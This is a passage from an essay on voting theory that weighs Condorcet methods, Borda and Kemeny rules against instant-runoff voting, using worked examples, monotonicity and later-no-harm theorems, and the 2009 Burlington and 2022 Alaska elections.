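| C, A, B | 74 | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| C, B, A | 73 | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

A, B, C is the most probable ranking in both columns. But the probability that a candidate is the best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put that candidate first. When voters are right 51 percent of the time, this sum is about 48 percent for A and just over 50 percent for B. B is ahead because the ranking B, C, A agrees with 130 votes, while A, C, B agrees with only 113.

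A is more likely than B to be the best candidate when

*r*^170 + *r*^113 > *r*^169 + *r*^130.

The two sides are equal when *r* is about 1.062, which makes *p* about 51.5 percent. B is more likely to be the best below that level of accuracy, and A is more likely to be the best above it.

Borda's rule appears here because, when voters are barely better than chance, *r* is only just above 1 and *r*^*s* grows almost linearly with *s*. A candidate's probability of being the best then depends on the combined agreement of the two rankings that put that candidate first, which is 283 for A, 299 for B and 147 for C. Each figure is twice the candidate's total pairwise votes, plus 81, so the candidates finish in the same order as in a Borda count.

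This weakens Condorcet's objection that Borda's method lets opinions of C affect the choice between A and B. If the candidates have a true order, as Condorcet assumed, those opinions are relevant. If voters are right 51 percent of the time, the vote of 41 to 40 alone makes it 51 percent likely that A is better than B. Including the votes on C lowers this to about 49 percent, because B beat C by more than A did, which is evidence of B's quality.

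The range in which B is the better choice is narrow, and it shrinks as the electorate grows. With 8,100 independent voters and the same proportions of ballots, the threshold would be about 50.015 percent. But if those voters belonged to 81 groups of 100, and everyone in a group copied the same person, there would be only 81 independent opinions and the threshold would go back to 51.5 percent. So in a large election, the difference between the most likely ranking and the candidate most likely to be best matters mainly when voters make the same mistakes.

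### Moving a candidate up

Ranking and electing also conflict over what should happen when voters come to like a candidate more. Balinski, Jennings and Laraki (2009), in *Monotonic incompatibility between electing and ranking*, contrasted Borda's method, which gives points to candidates, with Condorcet's, which gives points to whole rankings. They considered Borda's method appropriate for electing and Condorcet's for ranking.

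In *Judge: Don't Vote!*, Balinski and Laraki explain the two conditions behind this result. A rule is choice-monotone if moving a candidate up on some ballots never makes that candidate finish lower. It is rank-monotone if moving the winner up keeps the winner first and the others in the same order. The theorem is that no rule can satisfy both if it treats voters and candidates equally and follows the voters when they are unanimous.

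The Borda count is choice-monotone, since a candidate who moves up a ballot gains points and no other candidate does. But it is not rank-monotone. In the 100-voter election, C has 125 points, A has 93 and B has 82. If 12 of A's supporters move C from second place to first, A loses 12 points and falls to 81, just below B. This reverses the order of A and B, even though the 12 voters only raised C, who was already winning, and nobody changed their preference between A and B.

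This cannot happen under Kemeny's rule. Moving the winner up adds the same amount of agreement to every ranking that has the winner on top, and no other ranking gains more, so the ranking that was ahead stays ahead. By the theorem, Kemeny's rule cannot also be choice-monotone.

The switch between A and B doesn't matter to someone who only wants to fill an office, because C wins either way, but it would be a serious fault in a competition that also awards a silver medal.

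Balinski and Laraki describe a similar fault at the 1997 European figure skating championships, where officials combined the judges' rankings. Before A. Vlascenko performed, V. Zagorodniuk was second and P. Candeloro third. Vlascenko finished only sixth, but the new rankings put Candeloro ahead of Zagorodniuk. After an outcry, the International Skating Union changed its rules.

They report a second theorem about this kind of reversal, which shows that no rule can meet three conditions at once. Removing the last-placed candidate must leave the order of the others unchanged. After a balanced cycle is added, a candidate whom every original voter puts first must still win, and a candidate whom every original voter puts last must still come last. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, C, B, and we add two voters for each of A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A must win and B must come last. If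 B leaves, the first condition keeps A ahead of C, but four of the seven voters prefer C to A. Three of them cancel against the three who prefer A, which leaves one voter who puts C first, so C must win.

This proof assumes that adding a cycle should change nothing, which Saari argued and Risse denied. A defender of Condorcet who agrees with Risse can reject the second requirement. The theorem about moving candidates up does not need that assumption, so it is harder to avoid.

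Balinski and Laraki concluded that voters should grade candidates instead of ranking them. They tested their own method, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade, on 457 voters in Fresnes during the French Socialist primary of 2011. Martine Aubry was the Condorcet winner, beating François Hollande with 50.2 percent. But 50.3 percent of the voters graded Hollande "Excellent" or better, compared with 48.5 percent for Aubry, so Hollande won on grades, though both margins were tiny.

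### From first place to the office

A ranking also cannot show whether the candidate at the top is good enough. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), in *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic*, give an example with 26 voters who rank three candidates and also mark which ones they approve of:

| Voters | Approved, in order | Not approved, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C | – |
| 4 | B, A, C | – |
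| 8 | B | A, C |
| 9 | C | A, B |

In a vote among 26 people, A beats B by 14 to 12 and C by 17 to 9, and B beats C by 17 to 9. The majorities form the ranking A, B, C without a cycle, but 17 voters disapprove of A, while 17 approve of B and 18 approve of C. The method that Camps and colleagues propose elects B.

They also quote Condorcet, who wrote in 1789 that it is generally more important to be sure of electing worthy men than to have a small chance of electing the worthiest. Someone who accepts this could agree that A comes first in the correct ranking and still not want A elected.

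The Condorcet winner may still be the right person to elect, but coming first in a ranking does not by itself show this. A further argument is needed, such as that a majority could overthrow any other winner or that a divided electorate should have a compromise candidate.

Instant-runoff voting also elects B for the 26 voters, eliminating A first because A has only five first preferences. Supporters of that method might take some comfort from this. But a candidate with few first preferences can still have wide approval. In the 100-voter election, C has the fewest first preferences, but if every voter approved of their top two candidates, C would have 100 approvals, A 53 and B 47.

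Kemeny's rule also puts C first in that election, ranking the candidates C, A, B. On the same assumptions as for the 81 voters, C is the most likely to be the best candidate whenever voters are right more than half the time. If they are right 51 percent of the time, C has about a 66 percent chance of being the best and A has about a 22 percent chance. The difference between ranking and electing therefore gives no reason to prefer A, and anyone who thinks A's 40 first preferences should count for more needs a separate argument for that.

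## The mandate argument for instant-runoff voting, 2010–2025

Anyone who argues that A should win the 100-voter election has to explain why A's 40 first preferences should outweigh the preference of 60 voters for C. Morton gives the fullest explanation. He joined an argument that began in Britain in 2010, when the government was planning a referendum on electing the House of Commons by instant-runoff voting.

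### The argument in Britain

The political scientist Felsenthal (2010) called the method "highly paradoxical" and recommended Kemeny's rule or Copeland's, which elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins. His colleague Machover (2010), in *The underlying assumptions of electoral systems*, distinguished the political choices behind a voting rule from its mathematical properties. He considered it a political choice whether to make majority rule the overriding principle, but for those who do, he called Condorcet's principle its "straightforward natural generalization" to more than two candidates. He held that when there is no Condorcet winner, majority rule needs another principle to supplement it, unless officials draw lots.

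Morton reports that critics often consider it a "fatal deficiency" to pass over a Condorcet winner, citing the version that Machover (2012) published. "Fatal" is Morton's word, and Machover's position is more conditional. A defender of instant-runoff voting can reply, as Morton does, that majority rule is not the only principle that matters and that Condorcet's way of extending it is not the only one.

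Ritchie and Gardini (2010) wrote *Putting paradoxes into perspective* as campaigners for the reform, in reply to Felsenthal. Ken Ritchie had just stepped down as head of Britain's Electoral Reform Society. British voters had rejected the reform by 68 percent to 32 by the time the final version was published (Ritchie and Gardini, 2012).

Ritchie and Gardini's main objection to pairwise methods was that they give every comparison on a ballot the same weight. They doubted that, when a voter ranks eight candidates from A to H, the preference for G over H should matter as much as the preference for A over B. They had filled in long ballots themselves and found the lower rankings somewhat arbitrary. Some voters just number the remaining names down the page. In 1931 Winston Churchill had complained that instant-runoff voting would let "the most worthless votes of the most worthless candidates" decide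 elections. Ritchie and Gardini thought this was a better objection to pairwise methods, since instant-runoff voting counts a lower preference only after the candidates ranked above it have been eliminated.

This is a good reason to distrust comparisons near the bottom of a long ballot. It is weaker in the 100-voter election, because C's majorities there depend on first and second choices, and Ritchie and Gardini accept that many voters have a clear second choice.

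They also gave an example in which voters need not rank everyone:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 22 | A |
| 18 | A, D |
| 15 | B, D, A |
| 10 | B, C, D |
| 10 | B, D, C |
| 11 | C, D, A |
| 3 | C, B, D |
| 11 | C, D, B |

Nobody puts D first, but D beats A by 60 to 40, B by 40 to 38 and C by 43 to 35. Instant-runoff voting eliminates D and then C, and A beats B by 51 to 49. Ritchie and Gardini could not imagine voters understanding a victory for D. A colleague suggested that officials could announce the three pairwise results instead, but Ritchie and Gardini expected people to notice that nobody had put D first.

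Ritchie and Gardini blamed A's defeat under Condorcet's criterion on the 18 supporters of A who put D second. Those second preferences do matter, because without them B beats D by 38 to 22. But that creates a majority cycle, and by Ritchie and Gardini's own calculation Kemeny's rule would then elect B. Under that rule, the 18 voters' second preferences changed the winner from B, whom they had not ranked, to D. The example does not show that those preferences hurt A, although a second preference can hurt a voter's first choice under a pairwise method, as Ritchie and Gardini feared.

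### Later-no-harm

Instant-runoff voting satisfies later-no-harm, the guarantee that voters never hurt a candidate by ranking others below that candidate. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) proves a version of this for the single transferable vote, showing that voters never hurt a candidate by reordering the names below that candidate.

Woodall (1997) showed that the Condorcet criterion is incompatible with many properties of this general kind. Nine voters are enough to show the conflict with later-no-harm:

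| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A |
| 1 | B, C |
| 2 | B |
| 1 | C, A |
| 2 | C |

When two candidates are compared, a ballot that ranks only one of them counts for that one, and a ballot that ranks neither does not count. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 4 to 3, and a rule elects A. If the two voters who ranked only A add C in second place, C still beats A by 4 to 3 and also beats B by 5 to 4. C is then the Condorcet winner, so a rule that meets the Condorcet criterion must elect C, and the two voters have made their favourite lose by naming a second choice. The three candidates are in identical positions, so the same thing can happen if the rule first elects B or C.

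Later-no-harm fits Mill's idea of "contingent votes", since it would be strange for a contingent vote to count against the first choice while that candidate is still in the race. Condorcet, who treated rankings as judgments, would have wanted a second preference to count at once. Requiring later-no-harm therefore assumes Mill's view of what a ranking means.

Later-no-harm also has a practical defence that does not depend on Mill. Darlington distinguishes criteria meant to elect the candidate who best reflects the popular will from criteria meant to prevent manipulation, and later-no-harm can help prevent manipulation by making it safe to give an honest second choice. But Nanson's twelve-elector case showed that an honest first choice is not always safe under instant-runoff voting. Green-Armytage, in *A Survey of Basic Voting Methods*, suggests letting voters rank a compromise candidate equal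 with their favourite.

A breach of later-no-harm can leave the voter better off. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a rule for elections without a Condorcet winner, gives a case in which a voter who ranked *c* first and *a* second adds *b* in third place. This changes the winner from *a* to *c*, the voter's favourite.

### The final pair

Morton argues that the winner under instant-runoff voting always has two kinds of support. If officials continue the count until only two candidates remain, the winner beats the other finalist in a pairwise contest. Both finalists, whom he calls the "dominant pair", have also had more votes than each of the other candidates at some stage.

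One can often identify them from the first count. If two candidates each have more first preferences than all the others combined, transfers among the others cannot lift any of them above either of the two. In the 100-voter election, A has 40 first preferences, B has 35 and C has 25.

Preferences ranked below the first finalist on a ballot, whether A or B, therefore have no effect on any count. Morton calls these preferences "silent". In the 100-voter election they include the second choices of 75 voters, all of them for C. He considers this silence a protection, since later preferences cannot spoil a vote for a finalist, but he accepts that it can also hide that a different order of elimination would have changed the result.

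Morton's guarantee for coalitions gives the method a stronger claim to follow majorities. If more than half the voters rank every candidate in some group above everyone outside it, the winner comes from that group. Suppose A has 45 percent of first preferences, B has 30 percent, and several smaller candidates share 25 percent. If everyone who does not put A first puts A last, the other 55 percent form a majority for the rest of the field. As the smaller candidates drop out, their ballots stay within the group, and B eventually wins with 55 percent. (Morton adds that a Borda count might elect A, but it never elects a Condorcet loser if voters rank everyone.)

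Unlike plurality, this protects a majority that divides its first preferences among several candidates. But it does not help to choose between instant-runoff voting and Condorcet's criterion. If a majority ranks a whole group above everyone else, each member of the group beats every outsider, so any Condorcet winner must also belong to the group.

### The one-third guarantee

Instant-runoff voting elects any Condorcet winner who has more than one-third of the votes at any stage of the count. Morton's proof uses his results about the final pair, but a shorter argument is enough.

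Suppose C is a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first-choice votes. C's total cannot fall while C remains, because officials only transfer ballots from eliminated candidates. As long as at least two rivals remain, they share less than two-thirds of the votes, so at least one of them has less than a third. C is therefore never in last place and must reach the final two. No rival can win a majority earlier, because more than half the voters would then prefer that rival to C. C wins the final because a Condorcet winner beats every rival head-to-head.

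C can reach a third through transfers as well as first preferences. Below a third, C's fate depends on how the other votes divide, and a very small difference can decide it:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | A | C | B |
| 49 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

C is eliminated first, and A then beats B by 51 to 49. But C would have beaten A by 74 to 26 and B by 51 to 49. C was eliminated because it had one fewer first preference than A. With three candidates, the majority that prefers another candidate to the winner can be arbitrarily close to three-quarters.

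Morton describes the method as a balance between pairwise comparisons and first preferences. This example is a serious problem for that description, because A's lead over C in first preferences is tiny and C's pairwise lead over A is enormous. Pointing to A's win over B, whom 49 voters put first, would not resolve the problem, because C would also beat B by 51 to 49.

### A Condorcet winner whom nobody puts first

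Morton's case is more appealing when the Condorcet winner has no first preferences at all. He gives this example with four candidates, in percentages:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B | D |
| 35 | B | C | D | A |
| 25 | D | C | B | A |

C beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and D by 75 to 25 in head-to-head contests. Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated first, then D. D's ballots transfer to B, who beats A by 60 to 40.

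Morton thinks it at least defensible to pass over a candidate whom no voter ranked first. He adds that nobody would object if A, B and D filled three seats under a proportional system, leaving C out. That is true, but each group would then have its own member. With only one office to fill, the supporters of A and D do not get the person they wanted, and both groups would rather have C than B.

He also points out that C's position depends on D's supporters. If enough of them put B above C, B would be the Condorcet winner and the count would be the same. Morton says this would take at least 60 percent of them, but 60 percent would produce a 50–50 tie, so it would take slightly more.

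The most natural reply on Morton's behalf is that C has persuaded nobody, and that these voters may know little about what C would do in office. The worry is reasonable, but second-place rankings do not show whether it is true. Instant-runoff voting also does not require any particular number of first preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's 19-voter election, it elected a candidate with only four, because the others had fewer votes when they were eliminated.

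### Liked or merely preferred

Alec Slatky makes the case more simply in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, written for FairVote. He argues that voters may prefer a Condorcet winner to each rival only because they dislike that candidate less. He imagines a strong liberal and a strong conservative with 40 to 50 percent of the vote each and a moderate with 10 to 15 percent. If nobody has a majority and the moderate is everyone else's second choice, the Condorcet criterion requires the moderate to win. Slatky asks whether the great majority of voters, who lean to one side or the other, wouldn't want their own candidate to have some chance.

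Voters on either side might prefer a chance of electing their favorite to the certainty of a moderate, but they would also risk electing the candidate they like least. If the two sides are equally likely to win, each of these voters is choosing between the moderate for certain and an even chance of getting their first or last choice. The moderate is better for any voter who values their second choice above the midpoint between their first and last choices.

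Slatky also says that Condorcet winners are centrist whatever the electorate wants. The median voter theorem does not support this. If most voters are well to the left, the median voter is too, and so is the candidate who wins every pairwise contest.

Opponents of the British reform made a related complaint. The think tank Policy Exchange (2010) objected that instant-runoff voting treats acquiescence as "full-blooded support", a distinction it took from the Jenkins Commission on the voting system. Policy Exchange doubted that a member elected with 50.1 percent after third preferences were counted was more legitimate than one elected with 49 percent under plurality.

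The winner's final majority also rests on comparisons, which is awkward for a mandate theorist. A's 53 votes in the 100-voter election include 13 from voters who ranked C first and merely preferred A to B. If C's 60 votes against A are suspect because 35 of those voters ranked B first, these 13 are suspect too. A mandate theorist can still point out that A had 40 enthusiastic supporters and C had 25, but plurality already elects the candidate with the most first preferences, so this alone does not explain why anyone should count the transfers.

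First preferences also depend on who is running. C's first preferences would rise from 25 to 60 in the 100-voter election if B withdrew, and from none to 40 in Morton's four-candidate election if A withdrew. A mandate theorist can answer that voters give authority in an actual election with actual rivals, and that a candidate who would have been popular in another contest did not win this one. That answer is consistent, but it makes a mandate depend partly on which candidates run, so a rival can take it away just by standing.

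### Whose ballots should count

Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, directly defend leaving some preferences uncounted. Two of the four authors work for FairVote. The paper compares candidates in pairs, as Condorcet did, but excludes a voter from a comparison if he or she prefers a third candidate to both and that third candidate finishes above the lower of the two.

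In the 100-voter election, the order of finish is A, B, C. B's 35 supporters are left out when comparing A with C, because B finished above C, and A wins by 40 to 25. Likewise, B beats C by 35 to 25 without A's supporters. But C finished below both A and B, so C's supporters are counted when comparing those two, and A wins by 53 to 47. Hyman and colleagues call this rule the core support criterion and prove that only instant-runoff voting satisfies it.

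They justify leaving voters out by appealing to freedom of association. A party's members may choose their candidate without help from its opponents, so when two candidates come from the same party, it may be right to ignore the other party's supporters. They had in mind the 2022 Alaska election, in which two Republicans faced a Democrat. They acknowledge that the argument needs information about the electorate that the ballots do not contain.

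This is persuasive for choosing a party's nominee, but in the 100-voter election A and C are competing for an office whose holder will also govern B's supporters. Under the criterion, whose opinions matter also depends on the result. B's supporters have no say between A and C because B finished above C, but they would have had one if B had finished last. Since the criterion is equivalent to instant-runoff voting, the proof alone cannot persuade someone who already objects to how the rule treats these voters.

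### When more support makes a candidate lose

Instant-runoff voting is not monotonic, which means that a candidate can lose by gaining support or win by losing it. Here is an example of the first kind:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | A | C | B |
| 34 | B | C | A |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 13 | C | B | A |

C is eliminated first, and A beats B by 53 to 47. If seven of B's supporters move A from last place to first, the first-round count becomes A 45, C 28, B 27. B is then eliminated instead, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so A loses because seven more voters ranked A first.

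Hyman and colleagues explain that the method works this way because it lets a weak candidate's supporters help choose between two stronger candidates, but does not give a strong candidate's supporters the same influence. When C overtakes B, B's supporters get to help choose between the remaining candidates, and they oppose A.

Morton illustrates both kinds of failure with one election of 4,800 voters, of whom 1,500 rank the candidates A, B, C; 2,000 rank them B, C, A; and 1,300 rank them C, A, B. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 2,800 to 2,000. If 300 of B's supporters put C first instead, A has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated, and B beats C by 3,200 to 1,600, so B wins by losing 300 first preferences. If 800 of B's supporters instead put A first, B is eliminated and C beats A by 2,500 to 2,300.

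The majorities in this election form a cycle, and Morton proves that the same is true of every three-candidate election open to both kinds of failure. If only one kind is possible, there is either a cycle or a Condorcet winner with less than a third of the first preferences. When A loses by gaining support, A beat B in the original final round and lost to C in the new one. The ballots changed only in A's favour, so a majority must already have preferred C to A on the original ballots. If C also beat B, C was a Condorcet winner eliminated in the original count, and if B beat C, the majorities formed a cycle.

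When B wins an instant-runoff election among A, B and C by losing support, B lost the final round to A on the original ballots and beat C in the final round on the changed ballots. B must also have beaten C on the original ballots, where B had more support. If A beat C on those ballots too, the original count elected the Condorcet winner, A, and the change pushed A into third place. If C beat A instead, the original ballots contained a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

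Morton concludes that these failures happen in elections that are difficult for any rule. This is fair when there is a cycle, but the 38–34–28 election has none, since C beats A by 62 to 38 and B by 66 to 34. A rule that met the Condorcet criterion would elect C before and after the seven voters changed their ballots. Morton's opponents can therefore cite the connection he found as evidence that some monotonicity failures happen because instant-runoff voting rejects Condorcet winners.

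Morton estimates how common the failures are with a model that treats every division of first preferences among three candidates as equally likely and splits each candidate's second preferences at random. About 2.1 percent of the model's elections are vulnerable to the first kind of failure and about 1.05 percent to the second. In three-quarters of the elections, one candidate has an outright majority, which rules out both kinds. Among the rest, the figures are about 8 percent and 4 percent. Morton thinks even the 2.1 and 1.05 percent figures overstate the danger, because real contests between three strong candidates are less common than the model assumes.

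Ritchie and Gardini looked for the second kind of failure in the 531 English constituencies of the 2010 general election, using polls to estimate second preferences. They found no seat that Labour could have won by having some supporters vote Conservative to eliminate the Liberal Democrat. This is weak evidence because the check covers only one party and one kind of failure. As printed, the check also requires the Liberal Democrats to have fewer votes than the Conservatives, the reverse of the order in Ritchie and Gardini's own illustration.

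Their practical point is stronger. To exploit such a failure, a party would have to predict the first count closely and then ask just the right number of its supporters to vote for an opponent. Parties are unlikely to try this. But the objection to non-monotonic rules has always been about fairness as well as strategy. A candidate who loses because more people ranked that candidate first has good reason to complain, even if nobody planned it.

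### How secure a Condorcet winner is

Morton also argues against worrying too much about rejected Condorcet winners. He proves that whenever instant-runoff voting fails to elect a Condorcet winner, some change to the ballots would create a majority cycle without altering any first preference or any stage of the count. He infers that such a candidate's position is "weak" and partly accidental.

In the three-candidate, 100-voter election, A's 40 supporters rank C above B. If 16 of them ranked B above C instead, B would beat C by 51 to 49. A would still beat B, and C would still beat A, so the majorities would form a cycle. Officials would not notice the change, because they never read how A's supporters rank B and C.

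The theorem shows that some such change exists. It does not show that a small one will do. Here 16 voters out of 100 would have to change their minds, two-fifths of A's supporters. Morton's own example with four candidates needs a larger change:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | A | C | B | D |
| 21 | B | C | A | D |
| 10 | C | A | B | D |
| 9 | C | B | A | D |
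| 28 | D | C | A | B |

C has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated first, and A eventually wins. But head-to-head, C beats A by 68 to 22, B by 69 to 21 and D by 62 to 28. At least 18 of the 90 voters would have to change their rankings before a majority preferred anyone to C, and Morton's procedure changes 25 voters' rankings.

By the same test, A's victory in the 100-voter election is less secure than C's position. If four of the voters who ranked C first, A second and B third had swapped A and B, B would have won the final count by 51 to 49.

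Morton has a better example of a fragile Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of the voters rank the candidates A, B, C and a third rank them B, C, A. The rest put C first and split evenly between A and B for second place. B beats C and C beats A by two to one, while A and B are tied. A few of C's supporters can decide whether B is the Condorcet winner or there is a cycle by changing their second choices. This is a weakness, but if C has slightly fewer first preferences than the others, the same few voters also decide whether A or B wins the instant runoff.

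### Thresholds and hybrid rules

Even if a good election rule should balance pairwise comparisons against first preferences, instant-runoff voting is only one way to do so, and it does not hold every candidate to the same standard. Suppose 15 of B's supporters in the 100-voter election switch to a new candidate, D, and rank C second. The first count is now A 40, C 25, B 20, D 15. D is eliminated and those 15 ballots pass to C. B is eliminated next, and C beats A by 60 to 40. C was the Condorcet winner with 25 first preferences in both elections, but won only when the other first preferences were split among more candidates.

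A more direct rule would elect the Condorcet winner if that candidate had at least, say, 20 percent of the first preferences, and otherwise use instant-runoff voting. This would elect C in the 100-voter election and B in Morton's four-candidate one. It makes explicit how many enthusiastic supporters a Condorcet winner needs to be elected under the first part of the rule. The threshold would be arbitrary, and a single ballot could decide whether a candidate reached it. Similar candidates could also split first preferences and all fall short, whereas instant-runoff voting can reunite those votes through transfers. Counting transferred votes towards the threshold would reduce that problem.

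Other elimination rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion. One elects the Condorcet winner among the remaining candidates if there is one, and otherwise eliminates a candidate and repeats the test. Another, which Green-Armytage lists as the "lowest two elimination runoff", eliminates whichever of the two candidates with the fewest votes loses the pairwise contest between them. A Condorcet winner never loses a pairwise contest and so is never eliminated. In the 100-voter election, B and C have the fewest votes. C beats B by 65 to 35, so B is eliminated, and C then beats A.

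These hybrids still use first preferences when there is a cycle, but a Condorcet winner can win without any first-preference votes, so they would not satisfy someone who wants a minimum level of enthusiastic support. Green-Armytage also lists a version of instant-runoff voting in which candidates may withdraw. If B could withdraw after the votes were cast, B could make C the winner, but the result would then depend on a losing candidate's decision.

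The best argument for keeping ordinary instant-runoff voting is that the threshold rule and both hybrids violate later-no-harm. If the 16 supporters of A in the 100-voter election dishonestly rank B above C, they create the cycle in Morton's theorem, and all three rules then elect A. The same 16 ballots would not change the winner under instant-runoff voting. The manoeuvre is risky, since two of B's supporters could defeat it by putting C first. But A's supporters would have a reason to hide that C is their second choice, and C's claim to win depends on those second choices.

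## What elections and reforms have shown, 2009–2026

In at least two American elections, instant-runoff voting eliminated a candidate who would have beaten every rival head to head. These were the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and the August 2022 special election for Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives. The full rankings from both elections survive, so the same ballots can be counted under other rules.

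### Burlington, 2009

Burlington had three strong parties. The main candidates were Bob Kiss, the Progressive mayor; Kurt Wright, a Republican; and Andy Montroll, a Democrat who stood between them politically. Dan Smith, an independent, and James Simpson, a Green, also ran. Wright had the most first preferences. According to Slatky, Montroll had 22 percent of them and Smith 15 percent.

Once Simpson and Smith were out, Wright had 3,294 votes, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554. Officials then eliminated Montroll, and Kiss won the final count. But the rankings give Montroll a majority over each of the others:

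| Contest | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 | 3,477 |
| Montroll against Wright | 4,597 | 3,668 |
| Kiss against Wright | 4,313 | 4,061 |

Subtracting the three-way totals shows that, of Wright's 3,294 supporters, 1,513 preferred Montroll to Kiss, 496 preferred Kiss to Montroll, and 1,285 ranked neither. Officials never used those preferences because Wright stayed in the race until the end. If 371 of the 1,513 had ranked Montroll first instead of Wright, their favourite, Wright would have come third and Montroll would have beaten Kiss, the candidate all 1,513 liked least of the three.

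Slatky thinks Montroll lost because he had not persuaded enough people, and predicts that electing him from third place would have caused a louder outcry than electing Kiss did. Nobody can test that prediction. Burlington's voters repealed the method in March 2010, by 52 percent to 48, and went back to a rule that required a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody reached 40 percent. That rule would have sent Wright and Kiss to a runoff in 2009, so it would not have helped Montroll either. Voters brought ranked ballots back for council elections in 2021 and for mayoral elections in 2023.

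### Alaska, August 2022

Alaskans first used instant-runoff voting to replace Don Young, a congressman who had died in office. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

| First preference | Total | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second |
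|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,647 | – | 23,733 |
| Palin | 58,974 | 34,078 | – | 3,659 | 21,237 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,070 | 15,478 | 11,262 |

(The entries in Peltola's row add up to 12 fewer than her total, which makes no difference to what follows.)

Begich went out first. His ballots gave Palin 27,070 more votes and Peltola 15,478, and Peltola won by 91,277 to 86,044. But Begich would have beaten Palin by 101,229 to 63,621. He would also have beaten Peltola, by 87,888 to 79,458, because Palin's supporters mostly preferred him to a Democrat. (Graham-Squire and McCune print a larger margin for that contest, 93,052 to 79,558, which does not match their own ballot figures.)

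Begich had 28.5 percent of the first preferences, and Montroll had 28.9 percent of the votes when three candidates were left. Both fell short of the one-third that would have guaranteed that a Condorcet winner was elected. In each election, pairwise majorities put the three leading candidates in a clear order, and instant-runoff voting elected the candidate who was second in that order. Plurality would also have elected Peltola in Alaska, but in Burlington it would have elected Wright, who was last of the three.

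The Alaska election also had several of the faults that theorists had illustrated with invented ballots. If 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. If 5,400 voters who ranked the candidates Palin, Begich, Peltola had stayed at home, Begich, their second choice, would have won instead of Peltola, their third. He would also have won if 2,583 of these voters had insincerely ranked him first.

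Hyman and colleagues' argument from freedom of association could justify ignoring how Peltola's supporters ranked the two Republicans. But the count also ignored how Palin's supporters ranked Begich and Peltola, and the argument doesn't justify that. Those voters had backed a Republican, and 34,078 of them preferred the other Republican, Begich, to the Democrat, Peltola.

Begich's claim to majority support is also open to objection. Nearly 30 percent of the voters ranked only one candidate, so his 87,888 votes against Peltola came from less than 47 percent of the electorate. Peltola's final total was 48.4 percent. In Burlington, Montroll was preferred to Kiss on about 46 percent of the ballots in the three-way count, and Kiss's final total was about 49 percent. When either side claims a majority in these contests, it means a majority of those who expressed a preference.

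### How often this happens

*BallotRank*, the newest count of American elections, covers 510 elections for public office from 2004 to 2024 and 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association. Of these 538 elections, 536 had a Condorcet winner. The paper discusses two, in Burlington and Alaska, in which that candidate lost. If there were no others, instant-runoff voting elected the Condorcet winner in more than 99.6 percent of the elections that had one.

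This figure makes the method look more reliable than it is, because many of the elections did not test it. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) describes an earlier set of 421 elections. In 228 of them, one candidate had an outright majority, and instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet method must elect such a candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune looked at 182 elections, all without a majority candidate. Burlington and Alaska are both among them, so the failure rate is at least 1.1 percent. That is still low, but a city that uses the method for decades could see one failure.

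*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) examines how often instant-runoff voting elects the worst candidate, which is a different failure from passing over the best. It covers three-candidate elections and several meanings of "worst". In a model that treats every possible set of complete ballots as equally likely, the instant-runoff winner has the lowest Borda score 1.8 percent of the time and the most last-place rankings 6.4 percent of the time. In some models of a highly polarised electorate, the winner gave voters the least total satisfaction in more than a fifth of elections. McCune and Wilson found such results uncommon in real elections.

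The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 ranked elections, roughly half of them political, and finds that instant-runoff and Condorcet methods nearly always produce the same winner. The institute concluded that the choice between them makes little practical difference. It thought Condorcet methods might be slightly better in simulated elections but preferred instant-runoff voting for practical reasons.

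On past ballots, a Condorcet rule would nearly always have chosen the same winners as instant-runoff voting. This weakens the case for replacing instant-runoff voting, but it equally weakens the fear that a Condorcet rule would keep electing obscure candidates whom hardly anyone ranked first.

### The missing cycles

Majority cycles, the main theoretical objection to Condorcet's approach since he discovered them, are rare in public elections. The two American elections without a Condorcet winner were local. In Minneapolis's Ward 2 in 2021, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In an Oakland school board election in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

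*BallotRank* reports a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, most of which filled several seats, and in all 328 of its Australian elections. However, Foley and Maskin (2025) mention a mayoral election in New South Wales that had none. Condorcet winners were less common in the small groups using a free online polling service, where only about 74 percent of 22,309 polls had one. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, and ties and narrow reversals are much more likely with so few voters.

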